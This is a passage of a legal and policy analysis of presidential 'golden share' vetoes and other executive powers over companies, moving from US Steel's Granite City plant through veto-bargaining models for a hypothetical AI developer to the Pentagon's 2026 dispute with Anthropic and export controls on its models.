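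Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called US Steel's chief executive, Dave Burritt, and said that he would not allow the plant to stop operating and that Trump would use the golden share, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025). In a television interview, Lutnick described paying workers at a plant that wasn't running as "nonsense".

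The company gave in within days. On 19 September it said that it would keep supplying slabs to Granite City "indefinitely" and had "found a solution", which it did not describe. Three days later the White House said in a statement, quoted in Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision to Stop Processing* (2025), that it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". US Steel would not discuss its conversations with the administration.

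Some accounts, including the Harvard Law Review's note *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, treat this as an exercise of the veto, but the White House's own statement describes a threat to use it. Under the charter, a veto would have required the company to ask for written consent and the president or his designee to withhold it. Neither side has published a request or a refusal. If neither was made, the government got its result through a phone call, without formally using the veto.

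Two months later, on 20 November, Trump wrote to US Steel, "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold the Class G Preferred Stock". He designated William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, to exercise his powers under the charter, and appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, as the government's director. Both appointments last as long as the men work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. The companies had described the director as "independent", and Shapiro may be independent of Nippon, but he isn't independent of the president.

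Trump's letter cites a sixth version of the charter, but The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* identifies the June text as the fifth, so some of the wording may have changed since June.

In December 2025, US Steel began restarting one of the two idle furnaces. It announced on 30 March 2026 that Granite City was making steel again, with about 400 new employees to support the furnace. U. S. Steel (2026) attributed the restart to customer demand and "ordinary course of business planning", and did not mention the golden share.

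### What the veto changed

The veto very probably kept slab processing going at Granite City. US Steel had announced that it would end the work, but reversed the decision within days of a threat from a cabinet secretary. The union had also objected, but its earlier opposition to the takeover had failed to stop the deal.

The veto's effect on jobs is less clear. The Harvard note says that 800 employees "would soon be out of work", but US Steel had promised to keep all of them on full pay. They might well have lost their jobs later, since a company is unlikely to pay 800 people indefinitely to look after a plant it doesn't use.

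The furnace restart is hard to credit to the veto. US Steel had shut down both furnaces before the government had its share, and the charter does not require the company to restart either one. Customer demand, if it is real, is enough to explain the restart. The veto might have contributed indirectly, because a company that has to keep a plant supplied with slabs has more reason to make them there. US Steel might also have wanted to please the president. But nobody has produced evidence for either possibility, and without such evidence the 400 new jobs should not be counted as a result of the golden share.

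The clause protecting the Granite City plant also expires soon. From 18 June 2027, while Trump is still president, US Steel will be able to close the plant without anyone's consent, even though the golden share itself is perpetual.

### Why courts have little to review

The government obtained the golden share under Section 721 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of private industry for national defence. Section 721 covers foreign takeovers.

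Judges cannot review a president's finding that a takeover threatens national security, and the Harvard note adds that the president may consider any factor that seems appropriate. The terms of a security agreement are not exempt from review, so a court could in principle ask whether they resolve the threat, but it would have to accept the executive's description of that threat. If a president has decided that the possible loss of steel plants endangers the country, a veto over closing them is an obvious remedy.

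Scott Lincicome, a trade expert quoted by Techdirt, argues that the danger was bogus because the US military needs very little domestic steel and buys none of it from US Steel. This is a serious objection to the policy, but a judge would have almost no power to act on it under Section 721.

Constitutional claims have a better chance. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the government must tell an affected company what it is doing, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The court also rejected the government's argument that courts cannot review anything the president does under Section 721. But the government can fix a procedural mistake by repeating the process, so a company that wins may only gain time. Courts have not settled whether *Ralls* lets companies bring constitutional claims about anything besides procedure.

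A dispute over how the government uses the share would be more ordinary than one over how it got the share, and a judge should be able to decide whether US Steel's plan for Granite City was a temporary idling. But someone would have to sue. US Steel has no outside shareholders to complain that the directors gave in too easily, because Nippon owns the whole company, and Nippon needs permits for its investments from the government it would be suing.

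Intel's case differs from US Steel's because the government cannot rely on Section 721 and Intel has shareholders who are free to object. Those shareholders have sued the board and the government over Washington's stake in the company, according to Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*. They claim that officials had no right to demand equity in return for grants under the Chips Act, which subsidises semiconductor makers.

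Courts may also be of limited use to the government. Bauerle Danzman asks how the government would make Nippon invest if the company ran into financial trouble and stopped. A court can void the sale of a plant, but that remedy doesn't apply when a company fails to spend money. The Harvard note is more confident that the government can enforce its rights. Neither view has been tested, because US Steel backed down over Granite City and processing slabs costs much less than building a mill.

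### The union contract in 2026

Neither the government nor US Steel appears to have announced another use of the veto by early December 2026. But the share became a factor in the company's pay talks with the United Steelworkers, whose contract expired on 1 September. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, said the union came to the talks with some job protections it would normally have to bargain for. He is quoted in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a republished Bloomberg Law article.

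The effect could extend even to US Steel's competitor Cleveland-Cliffs, in which the government has no golden share. The union was negotiating with both companies at the same time, and when one settles, the other usually accepts similar terms. Cleveland-Cliffs could therefore have come under pressure to match promises that US Steel had made to the president.

But the veto does not stop US Steel from moving work to non-union plants inside the United States, which was one of the union's main fears about the takeover. Labour experts also thought the company might be more cautious about wages and healthcare, since it would need the government's permission to cut investment if business worsened. Velazquez called the share "a wild card" under a president who is not defined by support for unions.

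The union and the company reached a tentative agreement in November, covering more than 10,000 workers at 13 sites. It includes $4.5 billion of investment at unionised plants and commitments to keep them operating. The union said the investment commitment gave its members more security than the national security agreement alone, according to WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026). Unions tend to praise their own contracts, and the members had yet to vote on this one. Still, the preference makes sense, because the union can enforce a contract itself but has to rely on a president to use a veto.

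### From a steel plant to a frontier model

The Granite City case is good evidence that an administration with a veto will use it readily. The argument for intervening was mostly about local employment, the plan arguably complied with the charter, and nobody was about to lose their pay. An AI developer that granted a golden share should not assume that the president would use the veto only in catastrophes.

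The case provides much less evidence about abuse. Keeping a steel plant busy is popular, and there is no evidence that Trump asked US Steel for a political favour or used the share against a critic. One episode under one president cannot rule out such abuse in the future. The case also cannot test the worst fears about a veto over AI, which depend on what the technology can do. Control of a steelmaker would do little to help a president watch opponents or replace disobedient officials.

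Lutnick also had an easier job than an official overseeing an AI company would, because US Steel told 800 people about its plan two months in advance and there was a union to complain. Outsiders get no such warning when an AI company uses a model internally.

Cooley and colleagues point out that nothing prevents CFIUS from demanding a golden share as a condition of a foreign takeover, so a foreign takeover of an AI developer could produce another one even without the president's involvement.

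The wording of the US Steel charter may be its most important lesson for AI. The charter lists the trade clause among actions that need consent, but the clause in effect requires the company to follow officials' recommendations. A similar clause could forbid Larkfield to "fail to follow" the Commerce Department's recommendations on which requests its models should refuse. Though it would look like another veto, it would let the executive decide which requests the models refuse.

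## How a right to refuse becomes a power to direct

The trade clause in US Steel's charter is worded to let officials direct the company, but a veto with ordinary wording can have the same effect. If the company needs consent to stop doing something, a refusal forces it to continue. And when the company badly wants consent, the government can ask for something in return, even something unrelated to the decision.

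### When refusing means carrying on

A right to refuse works as an order when a company wants to stop doing something. If the president refuses to let a steelmaker shut down a plant, the company has to keep buying materials, paying staff and running the machines. That is why a threat to use the golden share was enough to keep the Granite City plant processing steel. The president could use the same legal right to stop Larkfield from releasing a model, but Larkfield would then have nothing further to do.

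Two of the rights over Larkfield already work this way. Vetoing relocation forces the company to stay in the United States, and vetoing a charter change forces it to keep its existing rules. Neither has much effect on the company's daily work, but a small addition could change that. Suppose the charter also required consent before Larkfield stopped supplying a federal agency. Larkfield agrees to provide a model for translating documents, then learns that the agency is using it to watch protesters. The contract lets Larkfield leave, but the president refuses consent, so Larkfield must keep supplying the model. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, such a veto could have forced Anthropic to continue an existing service.

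Similar wording could also prevent a company from acting safely. US Steel needs government consent to delay its promised investments, and a developer's charter could require the same consent to delay training. Under such a charter, a president who feared losing the lead to China could have refused to let OpenAI pause its training in the summer of 2026.

Anyone drafting a golden share should therefore ask what the company would have to do the day after a refusal. The wording doesn't always make this clear. For example, a veto over changes to a model's rules of use could stop Larkfield from tightening the rules after an accident as well as from loosening them.

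This kind of order has limits. The president can only make the company continue what it already does, and cannot demand a new product. The company can also comply badly, by giving the work to its least experienced staff. An order to keep offering a particular model loses value as the model ages, unless the clause also covers its successors.

### A bargain over one release

Trading consent for a concession is harder to see, because the charter need not mention it. A simple model in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal 1978) helps to show who gains. In votes on public spending, such as school budgets, officials propose a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending falls back to a level the law has already set. Voters compare the proposal with that fall-back, not with the budget they would like best, so officials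 who want a large budget can get more than most voters want. The worse the fall-back is for the voters, the more the officials can get.

The same reasoning applies to Larkfield's next model. Suppose outside access is rated from 0, where nobody outside the company can use the model, to 10, where anyone can use it for almost anything. Larkfield prefers 10, and the president prefers 4, which might mean selling it only to approved businesses. Each wants the outcome as close as possible to its own number, and the model stays at 0 until they agree.

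Without a veto, Larkfield would choose 10. If the president can accept or refuse a proposal but cannot change it, the president will accept anything up to 8, because the president's preferred outcome, 4, is four steps from both 0 and 8. (The president is indifferent at exactly 8 and is assumed to consent, but 7.9 would work too.) Larkfield therefore proposes 8, so the veto moves the outcome by two steps without being used.

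If the president can set the conditions instead, and Larkfield can only accept or reject them, the president offers 4. Larkfield accepts, because 4 is six steps from what it wants and rejecting the offer would leave it ten steps away. The president gains four more steps by writing the offer, although the right to refuse is the same.

Formally, a golden share gives the president the weaker position, because the company makes the proposal. The president could announce that any proposal above 4 will fail, but Larkfield would have good reason to doubt it. If Larkfield proposed 7, the president would be better off accepting it than leaving the model at 0. To be believed, the president needs some reason to carry out a threat that hurts both sides, and one possible reason is that other developers are watching.

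Refusing several times does not solve the problem if everyone knows what everyone else wants. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews a proof that the proposer makes the same offer no matter how many times the other side can refuse and wait for another. In Larkfield's case, the offer would stay at 8.

Uncertainty does help the president. Suppose Larkfield thinks there is a 30% chance that the president prefers 3, and would therefore refuse anything above 6. If Larkfield proposes 8, it has a 70% chance of ending up two steps from its goal and a 30% chance of ending up ten steps away, for an average of 4.4. If it proposes 6, it will be four steps away for certain. Larkfield therefore proposes 6, even though the president would probably have accepted 8. This means a president can gain by seeming stricter than they are.

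The model also implies that counting refusals is a poor way to measure a veto's power. Cameron and McCarty point out that when both sides know each other's preferences, the proposer never makes an offer that will fail, so vetoes should not occur. The lack of any published refusal at US Steel is therefore consistent with either a powerful veto or an irrelevant one.

### The price of a threat

Even when the president gets 4, Larkfield is four steps better off than at 0. A president who can also ask for something unrelated to the release can take part of that gain.

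Suppose releasing the model is worth $10 billion to Larkfield, and the company puts the chance of refusal at 30%. If it asks for consent without offering anything, the release is worth $7 billion on average. If a concession would make consent certain, Larkfield gains by making it as long as it costs less than $3 billion. This assumes Larkfield is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average result. A company that might not survive a refusal would give up more.

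If a veto would cost Larkfield more than $500 million, the company would be better off accepting a surveillance contract that cost it $500 million in lost customers and staff. The president would then get the contract without casting a veto.

The general rule is to multiply the value of the decision by the reduction in the chance of refusal. If the contract would reduce that chance only from 30% to 10%, it is worth up to $2 billion to Larkfield. These figures are upper limits, because a president who also wanted the model on sale might accept much less.

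### What leverage depends on

Delay is an especially powerful threat against an AI developer because its models become outdated within months. Suppose Larkfield's $10 billion consists of $1 billion a month for ten months, after which a better model takes over. Waiting three months for an answer then costs Larkfield $3 billion, the same as the expected loss from a 30% chance of refusal. A steelmaker that waits three months to close a plant loses three months of savings out of perhaps twenty years. Wikisum's *McCarty*, students' notes on a 2000 paper by Nolan McCarty, says that a veto is useful only to someone patient enough to use it. A president with a four-year term can easily be more patient than a company whose model will be outdated in ten months.

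Larkfield would also need consent again within months, for its next model, whereas a company that wants approval for one merger can make a concession, complete the deal and worry less about the president's opinion afterwards. These repeated requests give the president a reason to carry out a threat to refuse even when refusing also hurts the president, since a refusal in March might lead Larkfield to concede more in June. But a president who took nearly all the profit from every release would leave the company little reason to train the next model.

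Leverage also depends on whether the president can make consent conditional on unrelated demands. That would be difficult under a statutory block, where the president would have to state grounds and a court could review them, but the US Steel charter places no such limits on most of the actions it lists. An AI developer has an unusual number of things a president might want, including cheap access for government agencies, fewer refusals to help the police and more favorable answers about the administration.

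A president may face little backlash for refusing to allow a release. Voters rarely miss a product they have never used, and outsiders cannot easily check a claim that an unreleased model is dangerous. Blocking an update that thousands of businesses were waiting for would provoke more opposition. Competition may make it harder for a president to monopolise AI, but it also reduces the backlash against refusing any one developer, because the public can use a rival's model while the president holds up Larkfield's.

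Finally, Larkfield has to believe the threat. A president who constantly talks about beating China might struggle to convince anyone that the government would keep the best American model off the market. If Larkfield put the chance of that at 5%, it would rationally concede no more than $500 million. Past conduct can raise that estimate, and developers saw the government interrupt sales of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

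### Three trades

The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD need export licences to sell their more advanced AI chips in China. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 in April 2025, citing national security. In August the companies agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from those sales in return for licences. Trump said he had originally wanted 20%, according to AP's *US will get a 15% cut of Nvidia and AMD chip sales* (2025). Nvidia had expected to sell about $7.1 billion of H20 chips in a single quarter, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) calculated that it would have owed $1.1 billion on those sales.

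In December 2025 Trump set a higher price for a better chip, announcing that Nvidia could sell its H200 in China if the government received 25% of the sales. A year later Nvidia's Jensen Huang described the negotiation to members of Congress in an interview under oath (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). Trump began at 50% and Huang suggested 15%. "And then when he decided 25 percent, I accepted that," Huang said (Cameron, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*, 2026). Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift" and said that Nvidia would "of course comply" with the same fee on its more advanced Blackwell chips.

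Huang's answer fits the calculation for Larkfield. Nvidia faced an almost certain refusal without a deal, so it made sense to pay anything less than the profit on the sales. The public cannot tell from the deal whether the chips were dangerous. If they were, the payment did not make them safer, and if they were not, it is hard to see why the government had blocked them. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, objected in 2025 that export controls "aren't bargaining chips".

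The deal also shows the harm delay can do. The first H200s reached China only in August 2026, after Chinese chips had taken over the market (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China (Stan 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). Washington was only partly responsible for the delay, since China was also deciding case by case which chips to let in.

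The main legal objection is that the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the licences, bars the government from charging a fee "in connection with" an application. An official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not mention the 15% payment. The H200 deal is more elaborate. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, and a new rule requires a laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China. The government charges a 25% import tariff when they arrive for testing. Chips for almost any use inside the United States are exempt.

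Dong (2026) argues in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that this separation of fee and licence is "formal, not functional". Trump said of the earlier deal that he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something", which sounds like raising revenue. Only Congress can impose taxes, and the Constitution forbids taxing exports at all.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) is more cautious. It doubts that a charge not meant to reduce imports fits the tariff law Trump used, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. But the government could reply that it collects the money on imports, that chips made in America would escape the charge, and that courts have traditionally deferred somewhat to presidents on tariffs. No court appears to have interpreted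 the ban on fees. Dong has the better argument about that ban, because a charge that falls almost entirely on licensed exports is hard to separate from the licence.

Winning in court might not help Nvidia, however. The Congressional Research Service points out that if a judge struck down the 25% charge, the government could deny the licences. Nvidia therefore has little reason to challenge the charge. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in January 2026, but they asked for company records, not for the deal to be cancelled. Dong thinks that rival chipmakers, cloud companies and some states could challenge the deal instead, because they can show that the licences or the payments cost them money.

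A second trade concerned speech. In July 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the film company Skydance's $8 billion merger with Paramount, which owns the broadcaster CBS. Bloomberg Law's *Paramount, Skydance Win Merger Approval, Set Aug. 7 Closing Date* (2025) reports that the administration first extracted concessions on political coverage and diversity practices. Skydance promised programming with a range of political viewpoints, an ombudsman for at least two years to review complaints of bias, and no diversity programmes at the new company.

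Earlier that month, Paramount had agreed to pay $16 million toward Trump's future presidential library to settle his lawsuit over a CBS interview with Kamala Harris, according to StreamTV Insider's *FCC greenlights $8B Paramount-Skydance deal*. The timing does not prove that Paramount paid in exchange for approval. The promises about news coverage raise a legal problem on their own, because federal law forbids the FCC to censor broadcasts. That law is hard to apply when a company volunteers to appoint an ombudsman. Much the same difficulty would arise if an AI developer volunteered to have its model's political answers reviewed.

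The third trade involved TikTok. A federal law required its Chinese owner to sell the American business or close it, and Trump repeatedly extended the deadline while the White House helped arrange a sale. The new investors are due to pay the government about $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *US to Receive $10 Billion Fee for TikTok Deal, WSJ Reports* (2026). Geo News' *Trump administration set to receive $10bn fee for brokering TikTok deal* reports that they paid about $2.5 billion of it when the deal closed, and that officials defended the fee by citing Trump's part in rescuing the app and negotiating with China. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) puts the value of the business at around $14 billion and calls that extremely low for a company with roughly as much advertising revenue every year. The low price may have made the fee easier to afford. Investors in two rival companies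 have sued to reverse Trump's approval of the deal.

In each of these trades, the government used powers that Congress had created, not a golden share. In the chip case, Congress had also banned fees, so supporters of a statutory block cannot rely on a ban on payments to prevent this kind of bargaining.

### Narrow lists, expiry dates and outside options

Defenders of golden shares can reply that the government's leverage has limits. The veto may cover only a few decisions, it may expire, and the company may have another option if the government refuses.

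A short list does reduce the occasions for bargaining. If Larkfield needed consent only for a sale, a relocation or a charter change, and its founders planned none of these, the president would have very little to trade. But when a listed decision did come up, the list would not limit what the president could ask for in return for consent. If a sale were worth $10 billion more to the founders than keeping the company, and there were a 30% chance of refusal, concessions of up to $3 billion would still be justified to remove that risk.

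An outside option changes what happens when the two sides fail to agree. If the charter let Larkfield supply some customers without anyone's permission, a refusal would leave access to the model at 3 or 6 on the line instead of at 0.

| Access if they fail to agree | Outcome if the president can only accept or refuse | Outcome if the president sets the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
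| 6 | 6 | 6 |

A fall-back of 3 does not protect Larkfield from a president who sets the conditions, because Larkfield still prefers 4 to 3. A fall-back of 6 does protect it, because Larkfield can reject anything lower. A fall-back therefore protects the company only if it is better for the company than what the president wanted to impose.

In the middle column, where the president can only accept or refuse, Larkfield does best with the worst fall-back. The president accepts 8 to avoid 0, but has no reason to accept 8 when refusing would produce 3 or 6. Giving Larkfield more freedom to act alone is therefore useful mainly if the president can already dictate terms.

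Larkfield's most realistic fallback may be to use the model internally. If a model that it could not release were still worth $6 billion for the company's own research, a refusal would cost Larkfield $4 billion instead of $10 billion. At a 30% risk of refusal, the most it would rationally concede falls from $3 billion to $1.2 billion. The developer best able to resist the president would then be the one that least needs to release its models to the public. That limits the concentration of power in government by leaving more power with the founders.

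Expiry dates help only if they come soon enough. A two-year limit on a veto protects the owner of a steel plant, who can wait because two years is short compared with the life of the plant. Larkfield's model has a commercial life of less than two years, so the same veto would in effect be permanent for that model. If the right expired in three months, a refusal would cost Larkfield $3 billion in lost sales, and a 30% chance of that would justify concessions of up to $900 million.

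A deadline for each decision would suit AI better. If the charter treated silence as consent after 30 days, a president could delay the model for only a month without answering, which would cost Larkfield $1 billion instead of $3 billion. The president could still refuse outright, but only in writing, and Congress and the press could then ask about the refusal.

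## Powers the US executive already has over AI developers

If a golden share's deadline ran out, a president could still try to stop Larkfield's model under another power. The US executive already has several powers over AI developers, and in 2026 it used or threatened to use most of them. How much a golden share would add depends on how far these existing powers reach and what has limited them so far.

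### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a Korean War-era law mainly for getting things made and delivered. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains how it could apply to AI.

The executive's best-established power is to make a company fill a defence order before anyone else's. An AI developer given such an order would have to serve the army before its other customers. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software.

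The president can also make a company accept a contract it doesn't want but is able to fulfil, and can allocate goods and services on whatever conditions national defence seems to require. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. Presidents have otherwise barely used it since the 1950s, so nobody knows how courts would apply it to AI.

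The Defense Production Act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used this power in an executive order, since rescinded, that required developers to report on their training, safety tests and model weights. Republicans called even this reporting requirement overreach.

Allocation could come close to a veto, though none of these powers is one. If a president reserved all of Larkfield's computing capacity for the army, the company would have none left to serve the public. A judge would probably ask why the army needed all of it.

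The DPA also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The act was evidently still in effect after that date, because Trump invoked it again on 22 October to expand petroleum capacity (EconoTimes, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity*, 2026). It may now expire on 11 December 2026, when the current stopgap funding law runs out (Smith, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*, 2026), because that law probably extended the DPA to the same day. A House bill would extend the act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

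When the Defense Production Act lapses, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, but existing ones continue (Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*). The most recent lapse was in October and November 2025. Section 721 of the act, the legal basis for the US Steel golden share, is permanent.

### An existing product and a changed one

Suppose the army uses a translation model from Larkfield under a contract that forbids using it for surveillance of Americans. The government might demand faster access to the model, permission to use it without the surveillance clause, or a new version trained not to refuse surveillance tasks.

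Faster access is an ordinary priority order. The other two demands depend on whether the government is asking for something Larkfield already makes.

If the government only wants the clause removed, it can argue that the model's weights stay the same and that the Defense Production Act lets the president set conditions. Larkfield can reply that its rules are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power favours the government, but quotes another legal scholar, Charlie Bullock, as saying that neither argument is "a slam dunk".

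A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The regulations let a company reject priority orders for things it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Some agencies claim they can order new products anyway. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to give them that power. The government has a textual argument, because the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But the Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of presidents who claim very large powers under vague laws.

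Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech question that the courts haven't settled. If a developer's training choices are like an editor's choices, an order to remove a model's objections to surveillance might compel the company to express values it rejects.

The FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones are a partial precedent. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to give courts that authority. The government would have a stronger case under the Defense Production Act, which gives it a power to compel, but a judge might still hesitate to make a company build something that undermines its own product.

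### The Steel Seizure case

The main constitutional limit on these powers also comes from a dispute over the steel industry. In April 1952, with a strike about to begin during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, including US Steel's. No law authorised this. Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief.

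Less than two months later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him because a presidential order must be authorized by an act of Congress or the Constitution, and his was authorized by neither. The DPA then allowed the government to requisition property, but the government considered the procedure too slow. Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so a president could not use it to take over an AI developer today.

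Courts often follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, weakest when Congress has opposed it, and uncertain when Congress has said nothing. The president would therefore start from a strong legal position in issuing a priority order for an existing model, and from a weak one in seizing Larkfield's data centres. For an order to retrain a model, the president's position would depend on whether the judge thought the DPA authorised it.

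A golden share largely avoids this test. The president would not need a law authorising each refusal, because Larkfield's own charter would forbid the release without consent. A court could still ask whether the executive had the authority to acquire the share. Intel's shareholders are raising a similar question about the government's stake in their company.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The contract terms always prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It had no technical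 means of enforcing them and could not see what the military asked the model to do.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to force it to comply.

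These threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the DPA would treat it as essential. But a threat can be useful even if a court would block the threatened action. Rozenshtein argued before the deadline that Hegseth only needed his threats to be believed, and that the legal uncertainty might be intentional.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Amazon and Google, which provided Anthropic's cloud computing, were also military contractors.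 If they had obeyed the ban literally, Anthropic could not have operated.

The government seems to have dropped the idea of a DPA order. A designation was easier in one respect, because it did not require an unwilling company to work for the government. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, a senior Pentagon official said in an email that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. By April, the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

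### Two courts disagree

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, so the dispute went to two courts. One law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive military system. The other, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a wider range of products. Companies must challenge decisions under the 2018 law directly in the federal appeals court in Washington.

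In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary ruling for Anthropic on 26 March and a final one on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its speech, had not given it a fair chance to respond and had misused the law on adversaries. The government's only justification was a four-page memo written after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin also treated the threat to use the Defense Production Act as evidence against the government, because officials would be unlikely to seek more of a product they believed a saboteur had made.

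In San Francisco, Judge Lin rejected one of Anthropic's arguments against Trump's order to the agencies. Anthropic had relied on the Steel Seizure case, but Lin held that it had not shown that the order clearly exceeded the president's constitutional authority. The Steel Seizure case seems to protect a company's property better than its sales to the government.

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military supplies during a war, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law, two to one.

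In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over a current military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

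Lin's findings weaken some of that reasoning. One set of refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

Still, an army can reasonably avoid a model that might refuse a task during an operation. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, contending that Lin gave the military's uncertainty too little weight. This risk is a good reason to buy from another company, but a much weaker reason to use a law against sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the appeals court for consulting a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant.

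On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse expects the court to grant it because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

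As the rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them, but it cannot bar those contractors from doing other business with Anthropic. The courts removed the part of the punishment that threatened the company's survival. Lin's first ruling came 27 days after Hegseth's announcement. Anthropic had the means to wait that long, but a smaller developer might have given in.

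### The June export-control letter

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with a letter signed by Howard Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person could access either model. This covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Another US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

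Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so an export rule led it to disable both models for everyone, including Americans in the United States.

The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce fairly often sends private letters like this, usually to chipmakers about particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

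The letter had two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. The first was the government's power under the Export Control Reform Act to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation meant to keep sensitive items from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing their use by those services, but that fear hardly explains a rule that also applied to Canadians.

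The government also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate such access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

A court might therefore have struck the letter down, but the case would have been difficult to bring. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies, so a challenger has to argue that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, did sue.

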